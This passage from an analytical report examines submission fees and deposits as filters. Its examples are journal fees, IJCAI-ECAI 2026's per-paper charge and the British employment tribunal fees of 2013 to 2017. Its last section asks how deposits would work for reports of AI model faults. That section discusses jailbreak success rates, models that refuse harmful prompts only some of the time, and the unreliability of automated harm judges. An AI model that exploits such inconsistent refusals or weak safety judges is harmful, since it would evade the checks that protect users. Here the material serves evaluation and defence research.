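Cotton's *Online supplement for "On submission fees and response times in academic publishing"* sets out the model in detail. Each author has one article and an imperfect private opinion of its quality. Some authors mind both fees and delays, some only fees, some only delays and some neither. The editor publishes a fixed number of articles, can have only a limited number refereed, and wants the published ones to be as good as possible. An author submits if the chance of acceptance multiplied by the value of publication at least equals the burden of the fee and delay to her.

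A small example shows why using a fee and a delay together works better. Each of the four groups has 100 authors, acceptance is worth $1,000 to every author, and their chances of acceptance are spread evenly from zero to 100%. The referees can handle 300 of the 400 papers. The journal can charge $500, or it can charge $250 and add a delay that impatient authors would pay $250 to avoid.

| Authors who mind | Chance needed with a $500 fee | Chance needed with a $250 fee and the delay |
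|---|---|---|
| Fees and delays | 50% | 50% |
| Only fees | 50% | 25% |
| Only delays | None | 25% |
| Neither | None | None |
| Papers submitted | 300 | 300 |
| Acceptable papers deterred | 25 | About 19 |

If the journal charges only a fee, an author who doesn't mind paying submits even a hopeless paper, while one who does mind holds back a paper with a 49% chance of acceptance. Adding a short delay first deters hopeless papers from authors who can easily afford the fee, so the journal loses almost nothing of value. It can then lower the fee, which brings back better papers from authors who found it expensive. A delay without a fee has the opposite fault, and in this example would also deter 25 acceptable papers. If the journal could keep out every paper with less than a 25% chance, whatever the author's circumstances, it would lose only 12 or 13 acceptable papers.

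According to an earlier working paper, Cotton's *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs*, journals that use delays instead of higher fees favour academics with permanent jobs, who can more easily wait, over those without, and also lower their own quality. In the same paper's analysis of rich and poor people applying for a permit, abolishing the fee helps the poor and hurts the rich, while abolishing the red tape does the reverse.

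Cotton's main result depends on assumptions that suit journals better than other institutions, namely that authors' wealth and patience are unrelated to the quality of their articles and that delay harms only the author. If a developer deliberately delayed handling bug reports, its users would remain exposed. Delay may also be losing its deterrent effect at journals, because someone who can generate another manuscript in an afternoon has little reason to mind waiting for a decision on the last one.

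### Why a price lets some authors send more than others

A $430 fee is more likely to deter a lecturer who pays it herself than a professor whose grant covers it, even if they have the same paper and the same opinion of it. In Fourie's terms, the fee selects the papers whose authors put the highest monetary value on the attempt, which depends partly on how much money they have.

Lawford compares a fee with a quota, under which each author may submit only a fixed number of papers and can't sell or give away the right to submit. In his model, each author has M papers of varying quality and can rank them correctly. He sets the fee so that it produces the same total number of submissions as a quota of K papers per author, then compares the average quality of the papers referees receive under each system.

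The result depends on how much authors differ in their response to the fee. Suppose each author has eight manuscripts, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the journal can review two per author.

| Authors' response to the fee | Average quality with the fee | Average quality with the quota |
|---|---|---|
| All find it equally expensive | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| Half find it twice as expensive as the others do | 0.750 | 0.833 |

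In the first row, the fee does slightly better because an author with four excellent manuscripts can submit all four. In the second row, the authors who mind the fee less submit four papers each, including some fairly ordinary ones, and the others submit none. The journal receives the same number of papers in both cases, so it could not tell from a count of submissions that half of its authors had stopped submitting.

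A fee is more likely to shut some authors out completely as manuscripts become easier to write. Each author produces more manuscripts, so the fee has to rise to keep total submissions steady, and it eventually exceeds what authors who are more sensitive to it would pay to submit even their best paper. Lawford's proof assumes an upper limit on how valuable a paper can be. The quota has less of an advantage over the fee if the authors who mind the fee less already have better papers.

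Authors need less judgement under a quota than under a fee, because they only have to choose their best papers, not decide whether each one is good enough to submit. Authors overestimate how good their papers are. At one large computer science conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance when about 25% of papers got in. But at the International Conference on Machine Learning, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

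Several institutions chose quotas in 2026. The preprint repository arXiv has limited each submitter to two submissions a month since 1 October, after monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* set an annual quota in July, after its submissions tripled in a year. *California Management Review* found its existing caps insufficient and introduced a fee on 1 September.

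### Evidence from fees that journals have charged

In *The Relationship Between Manuscript Submission Fees and Journal Quality*, Chressanthis and Chressanthis (1994) used a regression to link higher fees to higher journal quality, as measured by citations. Fees could produce this link by keeping out bad papers, but it would also appear if fees did nothing and prestigious journals charged them because authors would pay. Fourie's census also finds fees concentrated among the top journals, but he warns against inferring causation because rank, publisher, demand and subsidies all influence one another. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the *Journal of Finance*, which charges little more than half of what the *Journal of Financial Economics* does and is at least as prestigious.

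There is better evidence on how many submissions a fee deters. *Submission Demand in Core Economics Journals* (Zheng and Kaiser, 2016) used data on submissions to the main economics journals in 2008 and 2013 to estimate the effects of fees, rank, citations and library subscriptions. A $100 increase in the fee reduced a journal's submissions by up to 36 a year. The elasticity was −0.11, so a 10% higher fee went with about 1.1% fewer submissions.

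That is a small effect. To cancel out a 42% rise like the one at *Organization Science*, a journal would have to cut its submissions by about 30%. At this elasticity, it would have to nearly quadruple its fee, which is far too large a change for the estimate to be reliable. A likely reason for the weak response is that a publication in a good economics journal can help an author get a job or a promotion, so a fee of one or two hundred dollars matters little by comparison, particularly if an employer pays it.

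The estimate measures the number of manuscripts but not their quality. The elasticity would be the same whether the 36 missing papers were mostly hopeless, which would mean the fee worked well, or mostly from people without grants, which would mean it worked badly. Journals that charge may also differ from those that don't in ways the regression doesn't account for, and neither year's data reflects AI-written manuscripts.

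Changes in journals' fees should offer a cleaner test. Fourie matched 66 journals to a list compiled in 2019. By 2026, 23 of them had raised an existing fee in the same currency, one had lowered its fee, two had abolished theirs and one had introduced a fee. *The Revenue of Finance Journals* gives dates for some of the increases in finance. The *Journal of Financial Economics* raised its fee from $750 to $850 in 2023, and the *Review of Financial Studies* raised its fee from $300 to $430 in 2024.

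None of these journals appears to have published how the number and quality of its submissions changed afterwards, and *California Management Review*'s fee is only three months old. To show the effect of raising its fee, a journal would need to report how many papers it received, how many passed the editor's first screening and where the authors worked. Editors already have most of these figures, but the journal would also need to compare them with those of a similar journal that kept its fee the same.

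Journals could use submission fees to pay referees, but only ten in Fourie's census report doing so in any form. The most a journal could pay per report from fees alone is the fee divided by the average number of reports per submission. With the median fee of $143, half of submissions desk-rejected and 2.5 reports on each of the rest, that is $114. If the journal desk-rejected 80%, it could pay $286, because most authors would be paying for reviews of other people's papers. The census can't show whether referees would do more or better work for the money.

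### The $100 charge at IJCAI-ECAI 2026

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have traditionally charged nothing for submissions. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Bremen in August 2026 with its European counterpart, tried charging a fee. According to IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), every submission to the main, survey and special tracks cost $100, except for "primary" papers, whose authors appeared on no other submission.

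This rule was stricter than waiving the fee for each author's first paper. An author with one paper paid nothing, but if she added a second, neither was primary and she owed $200. A third added $100. Co-authors' other submissions also counted, so if five students each submitted one paper with the same supervisor, all five papers incurred the fee. The group could avoid it by leaving the supervisor's name off. Someone mass-producing papers under a different invented name each time would have paid nothing.

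Any of a paper's authors could pay the fee, within a week of the submission deadline. IJCAI seems to have ruled out refunds, telling authors in answer to one question that the fee would support reviewers' work. The announcement mentions no discount for authors from poorer countries.

The $200 fee for a second paper was probably too small to affect established researchers much. About 13.5% of submissions were accepted, so paying to submit an average second paper was worthwhile for anyone who valued acceptance at more than about $1,480. Someone who valued acceptance at $5,000 would have broken even with a 4% chance of acceptance, ignoring the work of writing the paper.

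IJCAI promised to spend all the fee proceeds on reviewers. Under its *PPI Reviewer Benefits*, reviewers who did everything on time and took on extra papers got free conference registration, and others got 50% or 25% off. Early registration for a regular delegate who wasn't a member cost $1,030, so it took about ten submission fees to cover one free registration. Reviewers couldn't transfer the reward or take it in cash, so it had no value to those who couldn't travel to Bremen. IJCAI carries unspent money over to the next year's reviewers.

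The 2026 conference received 6,342 full submissions and accepted 858, according to DFKI (2026), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. *Conference Information*, on the listing site MyHuiBan, gives 5,404 submissions for 2025 and 5,651 for 2024. The fee therefore didn't bring the total below earlier levels, but the comparison is weak evidence of its effect because the 2026 conference combined two events, its total includes tracks exempt from the fee, and submissions to AI conferences have been growing anyway. IJCAI also used software to detect papers written by language models and rejected those it caught, so even a clear improvement in quality could have had another cause.

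IJCAI doesn't appear to have published how many paid submissions it received. If half of all submissions were paid, the fee raised about $317,000, enough for roughly 300 free registrations. It would be more useful to know how the share of authors with exactly one paper changed from 2025, since the rule should have increased it. IJCAI has all the data it needs to assess the results, and said it would do so.

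Published reactions were few and mixed. Zachariah (2025), in *The Price of Peer Review?*, objected that $100 might be small for an American grant but was a lot of money for a laboratory in India. He worried most that the fee ignored why people submit so much, which is that employers count their papers. He also feared that students who couldn't pay would lose reviews they learn from, and noted that authors already had to review for the conference. Members of a mailing list for programming-language researchers were complaining about meaningless AI-generated papers. In that discussion, Tiwari (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, welcomed the fee as a deterrent but wanted the amount to depend on the author's country.

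Zachariah's point about money is weaker for accepted papers. IJCAI required an author of each one to attend in person, so a group that couldn't afford $100 would have had trouble paying for the trip to Bremen, though students could apply for grants. His point about feedback is stronger, because more than 86% of submissions were rejected and their authors received only reviews from the conference.

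### Authors who can't pay

Waivers are the usual answer to complaints that fees exclude authors. Fourie found waivers for authors in low-income countries at 88 journals and a student rate at 18. Even if all 88 are among the 113 journals that charge, about a fifth of the charging journals have no such waiver. Waivers based on country also don't help authors without grants in rich countries, or authors whose countries are just above the income limit.

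No journal or publisher seems to have reported how many authors use waivers of submission fees. The closest figures come from *A survey of authors publishing in four megajournals*, which asked authors in 2014 how they had covered publication charges. These are its results for the three journals whose authors could report an ordinary waiver.

| Journal | Waived | Paid from a research grant | Paid from personal funds |
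|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* | 11.4% | 30.3% | 10.8% |
| *PLOS ONE* | 4.5% | 52.0% | 7.8% |
| *SAGE Open* | 0.9% | 11.2% | 62.6% |

Authors could name more than one funding source. At *SAGE Open*, far more authors paid personally than received a waiver, and a noticeable minority paid personally at the other two journals. However, the survey covered only published authors, so it missed anyone who had seen the price and gone elsewhere. Authors who pay on acceptance also know that their paper will be published.

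Some research suggests that submission fees deter authors. Fourie cites work on accounting and finance showing that fees narrow the choice of journals for authors with fewer resources. It compared the affiliations of authors published in prestigious journals that charge fees with those of authors published in journals of similar quality that charge little or nothing. Academics from poorer institutions and countries tended to publish in the cheaper journals. The cheaper finance journals also covered narrower subjects, which may explain part of the difference. Because the comparison included only published authors, it can't distinguish those deterred by fees from those who submitted and were rejected.

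A journal that waives its submission fee loses revenue and has to review the additional papers the waiver attracts. Suppose 50 eligible authors a year pay a $200 fee, and 120 submit once it is waived. The journal loses $10,000 and has 70 more papers to review. Whether the waiver improves what the journal publishes depends on the quality of those 70 papers, not on the quality of eligible authors' work in general. Fourie's data does not measure the quality of papers that waivers attract, so the case for waivers rests on fairness until someone collects that data.

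Refunding a submission fee after a desk rejection most helps the authors the fee was meant to discourage. If the fee is $200, an author who puts the chance of desk rejection at 80% expects to pay $40, while one who puts it at 20% expects to pay $160. *Paying reviewers and regulating the number of papers* proposes the reverse, a $200 fee that works like a deposit because the publisher deducts it from its publication charge if it accepts the paper. An author with a 50% chance of acceptance then expects to lose $100, and one with a 5% chance expects to lose $190. However, rejected authors pay for everyone's reviews under this scheme.

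Neither refund helps an author who doesn't have $200 when she submits. Fourie notes that a journal could instead bill authors later, whatever the outcome, which would deter the same weak papers without requiring cash in advance. But the money would be hard to collect. Sherlock could deduct the charge for a failed appeal from a researcher's next winnings, but a journal owes its authors nothing, and an author whose paper has just been rejected has little reason to pay.

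## Fees for bringing a complaint: British employment tribunals

Workers in England, Scotland and Wales had always been able to bring employment tribunal claims for free, but from July 2013 to July 2017 they had to pay. Claims by individuals fell by about two-thirds, and those that remained were no more likely to succeed. A worker with a complaint against her employer can usually take it only to a tribunal, whereas an author can take a rejected paper to another journal. Someone who reports a fault that only one company can fix is in much the same position as the worker.

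### The fees and their purpose

The government charged one fee to start a claim and another before the hearing.

| Claim by one person | To start | For the hearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, such as unpaid wages | £160 | £230 | £390 |
| Type B, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination | £250 | £950 | £1,200 |

People with similar claims against one employer could share a group fee. A group of more than 200 paid £7,200 for a type B claim, or less than £36 each.

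If a claimant won, the tribunal would normally order the employer to repay the fees. The charge therefore worked much like a deposit, except that the refund came from the employer, which often didn't pay. The Supreme Court's judgment on the fees, *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017, reproduced in full by Employment Cases Update), cites a 2013 government study. The study found that even after enforcement action, 49% of successful claimants received their full award, 16% received part of it and 35% received nothing.

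The government mainly wanted users to bear some of the tribunals' costs. It also hoped to encourage earlier settlements and to discourage weak claims.

### Two-thirds fewer claims

Tribunals received 53,844 claims from individuals in the year before the fees, 18,480 in the first full year with them and 17,123 in the second, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017). The number of group cases fell by a similar proportion. The ministry had no breakdown by group size, so it could not tell whether cases from large groups, which paid little per person, had fallen less.

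Some of this fall would have happened anyway. Individual claims had been falling by about 8% a year as the economy recovered from the 2008 crisis, and the ministry's model predicted a further 8% fall without fees. In the first year, there were about 31,000 fewer claims than the model predicted.

Conciliation is a more serious rival explanation, and it may have helped to keep claims low, but it can't have caused the initial fall. From May 2014, people had to contact Acas, a free public conciliation service, before they could bring most claims. Claims had already fallen sharply by then. Tribunals received 4,969 individual claims in the last quarter of 2013, 64% fewer than a year earlier, and claims in the next quarter were down 59%.

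The government argued that workers were settling disputes in a better way. In a press release, the Ministry of Justice (2017) said that a record of more than 92,000 people had brought disputes forward in a year. This is a weak measure of access to justice, because the law now required people to contact Acas whether or not they wanted conciliation. The outcomes of those contacts are more informative, but the ministry's two estimates of them for 2014/15 differ widely.

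| Outcome | Based on a survey | Based mainly on Acas's records |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| Went to a tribunal | 29,000 | 18,000 |
| Dropped the dispute, partly because of Acas's help | 14,000 | Not counted separately |
| Neither settled nor claimed | 16,000 | 53,000 |

The survey's estimate of tribunal claims can't be right, since tribunals received only about 18,000 cases that year. The ministry thought Acas's records were probably more accurate on settlements and claims. By Acas's figures, the 13,000 settlements could account for less than half of the missing claims, and some of these disputes would have settled without the fees.

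Fees may also have made some employers less willing to settle. Commentators told the ministry that employers were delaying negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee. An employer that expects the fee to stop a claim has little reason to offer a settlement before the worker pays.

### Strong claims fell as well as weak ones

The success rate of claims fell after the fees were introduced, whereas it should have risen if the fees had mainly removed weak claims. It dropped from about 16% just before the fees to 12% just after, then settled at about 13%. These percentages include claims that the parties settled or withdrew. Among complaints that ended in success or failure, the share that succeeded fell from about 43% to 30%.

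The ministry published the percentages and the number of complaints separately. Multiplying them gives approximate totals for each outcome. One claim can contain several complaints, so the totals are larger than the number of claims.

| Outcome of complaints by individuals | Year before fees | Second year of fees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 19,500 | 5,200 | −73% |
| Unsuccessful | 26,000 | 11,900 | −54% |
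| Settled or withdrawn | 79,500 | 22,900 | −71% |

Successful complaints therefore fell more sharply than unsuccessful ones. This doesn't prove that the fees deterred strong claims more than weak ones. The share of unsuccessful complaints was already rising before July 2013, and conciliation also affected the later figures and may have settled some of the strongest claims before they reached a tribunal. Tribunals also had to dismiss a claim if the claimant neither paid the hearing fee nor applied for help with it, and the ministry's "unsuccessful" category probably includes these dismissals. Some claims may therefore have failed because of the fee itself.

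There is little sign of the improvement the government had hoped for. The ministry concluded that outcomes had not changed significantly, and the government accepted in court that there was no basis for saying only stronger cases were going ahead. Northern Ireland has separate tribunals that did not charge fees, so comparing their outcomes with Britain's would be a better test than comparing Britain's outcomes before and after fees were introduced.

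The fees didn't save much money. In 2015/16 they brought in £8.6 million, while the tribunals cost £65.8 million to run. That was only about 12% less than the estimated cost in the year before the fees, even though the fees had cut claims by two-thirds.

### Claims for little or no money

The fees selected claims by how much money was at stake, and people with smaller claims largely stopped bringing them. In race discrimination cases, 34% of successful claimants received less than £3,000 in the year before the fees, compared with 8% in 2015/16. The median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760 over the same period.

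The lower fee also deterred people at least as much as the higher one. In the first year, type A complaints fell by 69% and type B by 61%. In every region, claims for unpaid wages fell further than discrimination claims, although discrimination claims cost three times as much to take to a hearing.

A break-even calculation helps explain this. Suppose a claim is worth A, the fees are F, and the employer pays both the award and the refund with probability q. A claimant expects to gain from bringing the claim if her chance of winning is above

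F / (q(A + F)).

The table leaves out legal costs and the claimant's time. The last column assumes that half of losing employers pay in full and the rest pay nothing, which is slightly more pessimistic than the government study's findings.

| Claim | Fees | Chance needed if employers always pay | Chance needed if half pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 for discrimination | £1,200 | 7% | 15% |
| £5,000 for discrimination | £1,200 | 19% | 39% |
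| £900 in unpaid wages | £390 | 30% | 60% |
| £500 in unpaid wages | £390 | 44% | 88% |
| A written statement of job terms | £390 | 100% | Never pays |

The median award for unpaid wages was £900 in 2013, and a quarter of successful claimants received less than £500. Many of them would have needed to be nearly certain of winning for the fees to be worth paying. Few workers can be that certain, especially without a lawyer, and the government had abolished a procedure that let workers question employers about unequal treatment before making a claim.

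The last row covers workers who want to enforce a right that carries no payment. Like the unpaid critic in the first section's break-even formula, they can only lose money. Their claims can still matter a great deal. Without a written statement of her pay, hours and holidays, a worker may struggle to prove that her employer has broken any other promise. A temporary worker who wanted a declaration that her job was permanent had to pay £1,200 to take her claim to a hearing. Employment judges told the ministry that the number of claims without a financial remedy had fallen more than most.

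Charging in proportion to the claim would have been easier on people with small claims. The County Court, which hears ordinary disputes over money, charged £50 to start an online claim of up to £300. The ministry rejected this approach for tribunals because workers find it hard to value their claims at the outset and some claims have no monetary value. Bug bounties would face a similar problem if they based fees on the severity of the bug.

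### Why help with fees did not prevent the fall

The government offered to reduce or waive the fees for people with low incomes and few savings. Before introducing the fees, it estimated that at least 24% of claimants would pay nothing and another 53% would get a partial reduction on fees of up to £950. In the first quarter, only 15% of claims received any help with the initial fee. By early 2016 the share had risen to 29%, far below the forecast.

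The savings test excluded many people regardless of income. A claimant whose household had £3,000 in savings had to pay in full. Redundancy pay counted as savings, so someone who had just lost her job could be refused help with the fee because of money she was about to live on.

Those with less in savings then faced an income test. A single worker without children paid nothing if she earned less than £1,085 a month, and £5 towards each fee for every £10 she earned above that. If she worked 40 hours a week at the 2017 minimum wage, she earned £1,300 a month and owed about £105 for each fee, or £210 to reach a hearing. If half of employers pay, she would still have needed a 59% chance of winning a £500 claim to break even.

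The forms for getting help with the fees were also difficult. In the first months, about half of the people who were asked to pay the initial fee applied for help, but officials granted only 28% of applications. In one survey, 46% of mothers who had sought advice about funding a claim said nobody had told them they could get help with the fees.

In October 2015 the government simplified the fee waiver form and stopped routinely asking for evidence of income. The share of claims receiving help rose from 21% in early 2015 to 29% a year later, but the number of individual claims barely changed, from 4,193 to 4,117 a quarter. Much of the extra help may have gone to people who would have claimed anyway. These figures are more informative than any available on journal fee waivers, and they suggest that a waiver can reach more applicants without bringing back the people a fee has deterred.

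The government could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances. It did so 31 times in a year in which people presented 86,130 claims.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and lost in the lower courts. The Court of Appeal accepted that claims had fallen dramatically, but it could not rule out that everyone who stayed away could have afforded the fee and chose to spend the money on something else. No individual had testified that the fees had stopped them from claiming. By 2016, a parliamentary committee had concluded that the fees had a "significant adverse impact on access to justice", according to Osborne Clarke's *Employment Tribunal fees* (2016).

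In July 2017, all seven Supreme Court judges sided with UNISON and held that the fees had been unlawful from the beginning. A real risk that fees would prevent access to justice was enough to make them unlawful, and the judges considered the fall in claims sharp and lasting enough to show that risk. Fees also had to be reasonably affordable, so the government couldn't expect families to give up ordinary spending on things like clothes to pay them. The judges gave the example of a single mother earning £27,264 a year. Even on the government's view of what she could do without, she would have needed three and a half months to save the £720 for a type B claim.

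The court also said that a fee can prevent access to justice even for people who can afford it, if it makes bringing a claim "futile or irrational". This matters for any scheme that requires a deposit or fee, because a waiver for the poor does not help someone who can afford the charge but has little or nothing to win.

The survey evidence supports this distinction. The ministry estimated that between 3,000 and 8,000 people a year dropped their disputes, saying they could not afford the fee. Even the higher figure is about a quarter of the missing claims. The estimate left out people who never contacted Acas and those who said the fee was as large as the money they were owed.

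The judges also criticised the government for assuming, in its impact assessment, that tribunal claims benefit only the people who bring them. A successful claim can clarify the law for others, and employers have more reason to respect workers' rights if they know that workers can enforce them. Similarly, most of the benefit of fixing a reported bug goes to users who never reported it.

### After the fees ended

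Tribunals stopped charging after the ruling, and UNISON expected the government to refund more than £27 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals* (2017). In January 2024 a Conservative government proposed a much smaller fee of £55, but it lost office that July without introducing the fee.

Claims have since returned to roughly their old level. Harris's *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow* reports that tribunals received 50,000 individual claims in 2025/26. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records another 14,000 from April to June 2026, about the same as in a typical quarter before the fees. About 70,000 individual cases were waiting at the end of June, the most on record.

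Claims reached this level only recently, however. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that individual claims rose by 39% in 2025/26, which implies about 36,000 the year before. That earlier total was twice as many as under the fees but still a third fewer than before them. Compulsory conciliation continued after 2017 and may explain part of the remaining gap, as may changes in the economy. The ministry has suspended its figures on compensation while it moves cases to a new computer system, so researchers can't yet check whether small awards have become common again.

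### One claim at a time

In 2013, tribunal fees fell mostly on people who had a single complaint. A worker needs an actual dispute with an employer, and normally has three months to bring it, so she can't file hundreds of speculative claims at once. Tribunals also had no flood of machine-written claims to deter. They are therefore good evidence of how a charge affects someone who finds one fault and wants it fixed, but poor evidence of how it affects someone who submits a thousand reports hoping that one will pay.

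The tribunals also had fewer bad complaints for a fee to deter. Of the complaints that ended in success or failure before the fees, about 43% succeeded, whereas only about a quarter of reports to HackerOne are valid. A charge could improve the average report more where most reports are bad. The tribunal fees were also several times larger than the $100 that Jump charges for a Firedancer report.

AI has since changed one part of the tribunals' work. A worker who says she lost her job for a reason such as whistleblowing can ask for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep her pay going until the full hearing. Tribunals across Britain used to receive perhaps 20 such applications a year, according to *Applications for interim relief* (Walker and Clarke, 2026), guidance for claimants from the judges who head the tribunals in Scotland and in England and Wales. Most individual offices now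 receive about that many each month, and the applications often show signs of AI use. Few succeed, and tribunals postpone other hearings to make room for them. Clarke saw no obvious explanation for the rise in claims overall and described the evidence of AI's contribution as anecdotal.

The two judges did not propose a fee. Since June 2026, tribunals have by default limited these hearings to three hours, including one hour for the judge to read the documents, and they may cap the number of pages. If the parties send more than the judge can read, they must pick out the most important documents. These rules limit the work each application creates without charging anyone, but they don't stop people from filing more applications.

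## What a deposit would do to reports about AI models

An honest reporter is more likely to lose a deposit over a fault in an AI model than over a bug in ordinary software. A triager who follows the right steps can usually reproduce a software bug, but many faults in AI models appear only some of the time, and people may disagree about whether an output was harmful.

### Failures that come and go

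Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt in 5% of attempts. A researcher reports this with a $100 deposit, and the developer's checker tries the prompt 20 times. The chance that the checker sees nothing wrong is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the researcher forfeits her deposit whenever the checker can't reproduce the fault, she loses about $36 on average for a true report. If the checker tries the prompt 100 times, the chance falls to 0.6% and her average loss to about 60 cents.

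| How often the model fails | Chance of seeing nothing in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Below 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Extra attempts cost little if each is a single prompt and answer, but they can cost much more if an AI agent works on each task for an hour. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one agent program and $1.86 with another. A hundred runs with the second program would cost $186, which is more than the deposit.

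Models commonly respond differently to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts got different kinds of response across runs, so the model might refuse once and comply the next time. At temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5–12% still did, though some of these changes were errors by the AI judge that classified the responses. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, so a deposit would be especially risky for someone who reports that a model reproduces protected text.

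Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in answers at temperature zero to how busy the server is. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A thousand identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, although a test batch took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only whoever runs the model can make this change. If a developer doesn't, a reporter may lose her deposit because the server was busier when her report was checked.

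The checker may also wrongly reject a report after testing a different version or setup from the one the reporter used. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model's version, how the reporter reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and sometimes the reporter's location. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Adding the three fields would take almost no work and would prevent some wrongful rejections.

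A clean check proves very little about a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that fails at that rate with one that fails half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it barely helps distinguish them. If the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one verified failure is far stronger evidence than any number of clean attempts.

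Under a fairer rule, the reporter would state how often the fault occurs, and the developer would keep the deposit only if its own results would be very unlikely at that rate. For a claimed rate of 5%, the developer would need 90 attempts without the fault before an honest reporter's chance of losing the deposit fell below 1%. However, a dishonest reporter could claim a rate of 0.1%, which would take about 4,600 such attempts to contradict. The developer could avoid these tests by looking up the original conversation in its own records, as the organisers of Generative Red Team 2 could. This would show that the fault occurred once, which is enough to support a claim that the model can fail this way, but not a claim about how often it does.

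**Scores also vary between runs of the same test.** In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests AI agents on web development, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs that should have been identical. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports scores from 28.8% to 32.4% for one coding agent run ten times on the same test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. They estimated that a reliable comparison would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A researcher who reports that a new model performs worse than the old one could therefore easily lose her deposit, or get it back, by luck.

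### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Even if the reported behavior appears again, somebody has to decide whether it is a fault. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses as harmful. The table is based on the assumptions that those labels are correct and that a reporter forfeits a $100 deposit if the evaluator misses the harm.

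| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Average loss on a valid report | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | $6 | 20 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | $15 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | $44 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | $73 | 45 |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. If reports to a developer followed the same pattern and deposits were refunded only in clear cases, reporters would lose their deposits on at least 39 of every 48 valid reports. The pattern may be weaker in practice because a reporter can choose her clearest example, while Wan and colleagues used whatever the attack produced.

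Some evaluators count any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others require output that could plausibly hurt someone. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and most of the harmful responses it missed were misinformation. A developer can reduce these disagreements by publishing its criterion before it takes deposits, but researchers often don't state one. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

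Making more attempts also raises the chance of a false alarm. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 2% of the harmless responses. If its errors were independent and one flagged response confirmed a report, 100 attempts per prompt would confirm 87% of reports about prompts that never produce harmful responses. A careless submitter would then usually get her deposit back. The checker therefore has to confirm flagged responses by hand or require more than one flagged response per report.

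Other studies find that automated judges often miss harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with majority votes by people on 596 responses. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, while a classifier trained for the task caught 97%. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it called safe. If that judge had decided who kept a deposit, almost all of its mistakes would have gone against the reporter. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), many judges did little better than random guessing when they graded the outputs of models under attack.

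How much AI judges agree also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six AI models whether responses were safe. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement in English was 0.60 on violence and similar subjects, but −0.04 on subjects such as financial advice and automated decisions about people. A panel of AI judges would therefore offer little protection to somebody who reports bad financial advice.

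Human reviewers can also disagree about whether a response is harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests models for harms to disabled people, human raters disagreed on 143 of 525 responses. A fifth rater then judged 57 of those harmful. If each response had been reported with a deposit, a company that rejected every disputed report would have kept 57 deposits that it would have returned under the fifth rater's judgments.

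Some studies also found good agreement between judges. Agreement among the seventeen people who rated responses for *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) was 0.80 on a similar scale, though only 0.53 for responses from Claude Sonnet 3.5. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, on a sample of 80. Judges can therefore be reliable on some material, and before taking deposits, a developer could find out which material by having several people independently judge a hundred past reports.

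### Which reports a checker can settle

In *SoK*, a review of systems in which AI agents hire and pay each other, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separate tasks with a checkable condition for acceptance from tasks that need judgement. They also distinguish between a verification system's task of rejecting bad work and its task of giving people who did good work a way to get it accepted at reasonable cost. A deposit helps with rejecting bad work, but it makes the system's failures to accept good work more expensive for the people who submitted it. How much more expensive depends on what they submitted.

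| Submission | What the checker has to do | Why a valid one might fail | Use of a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
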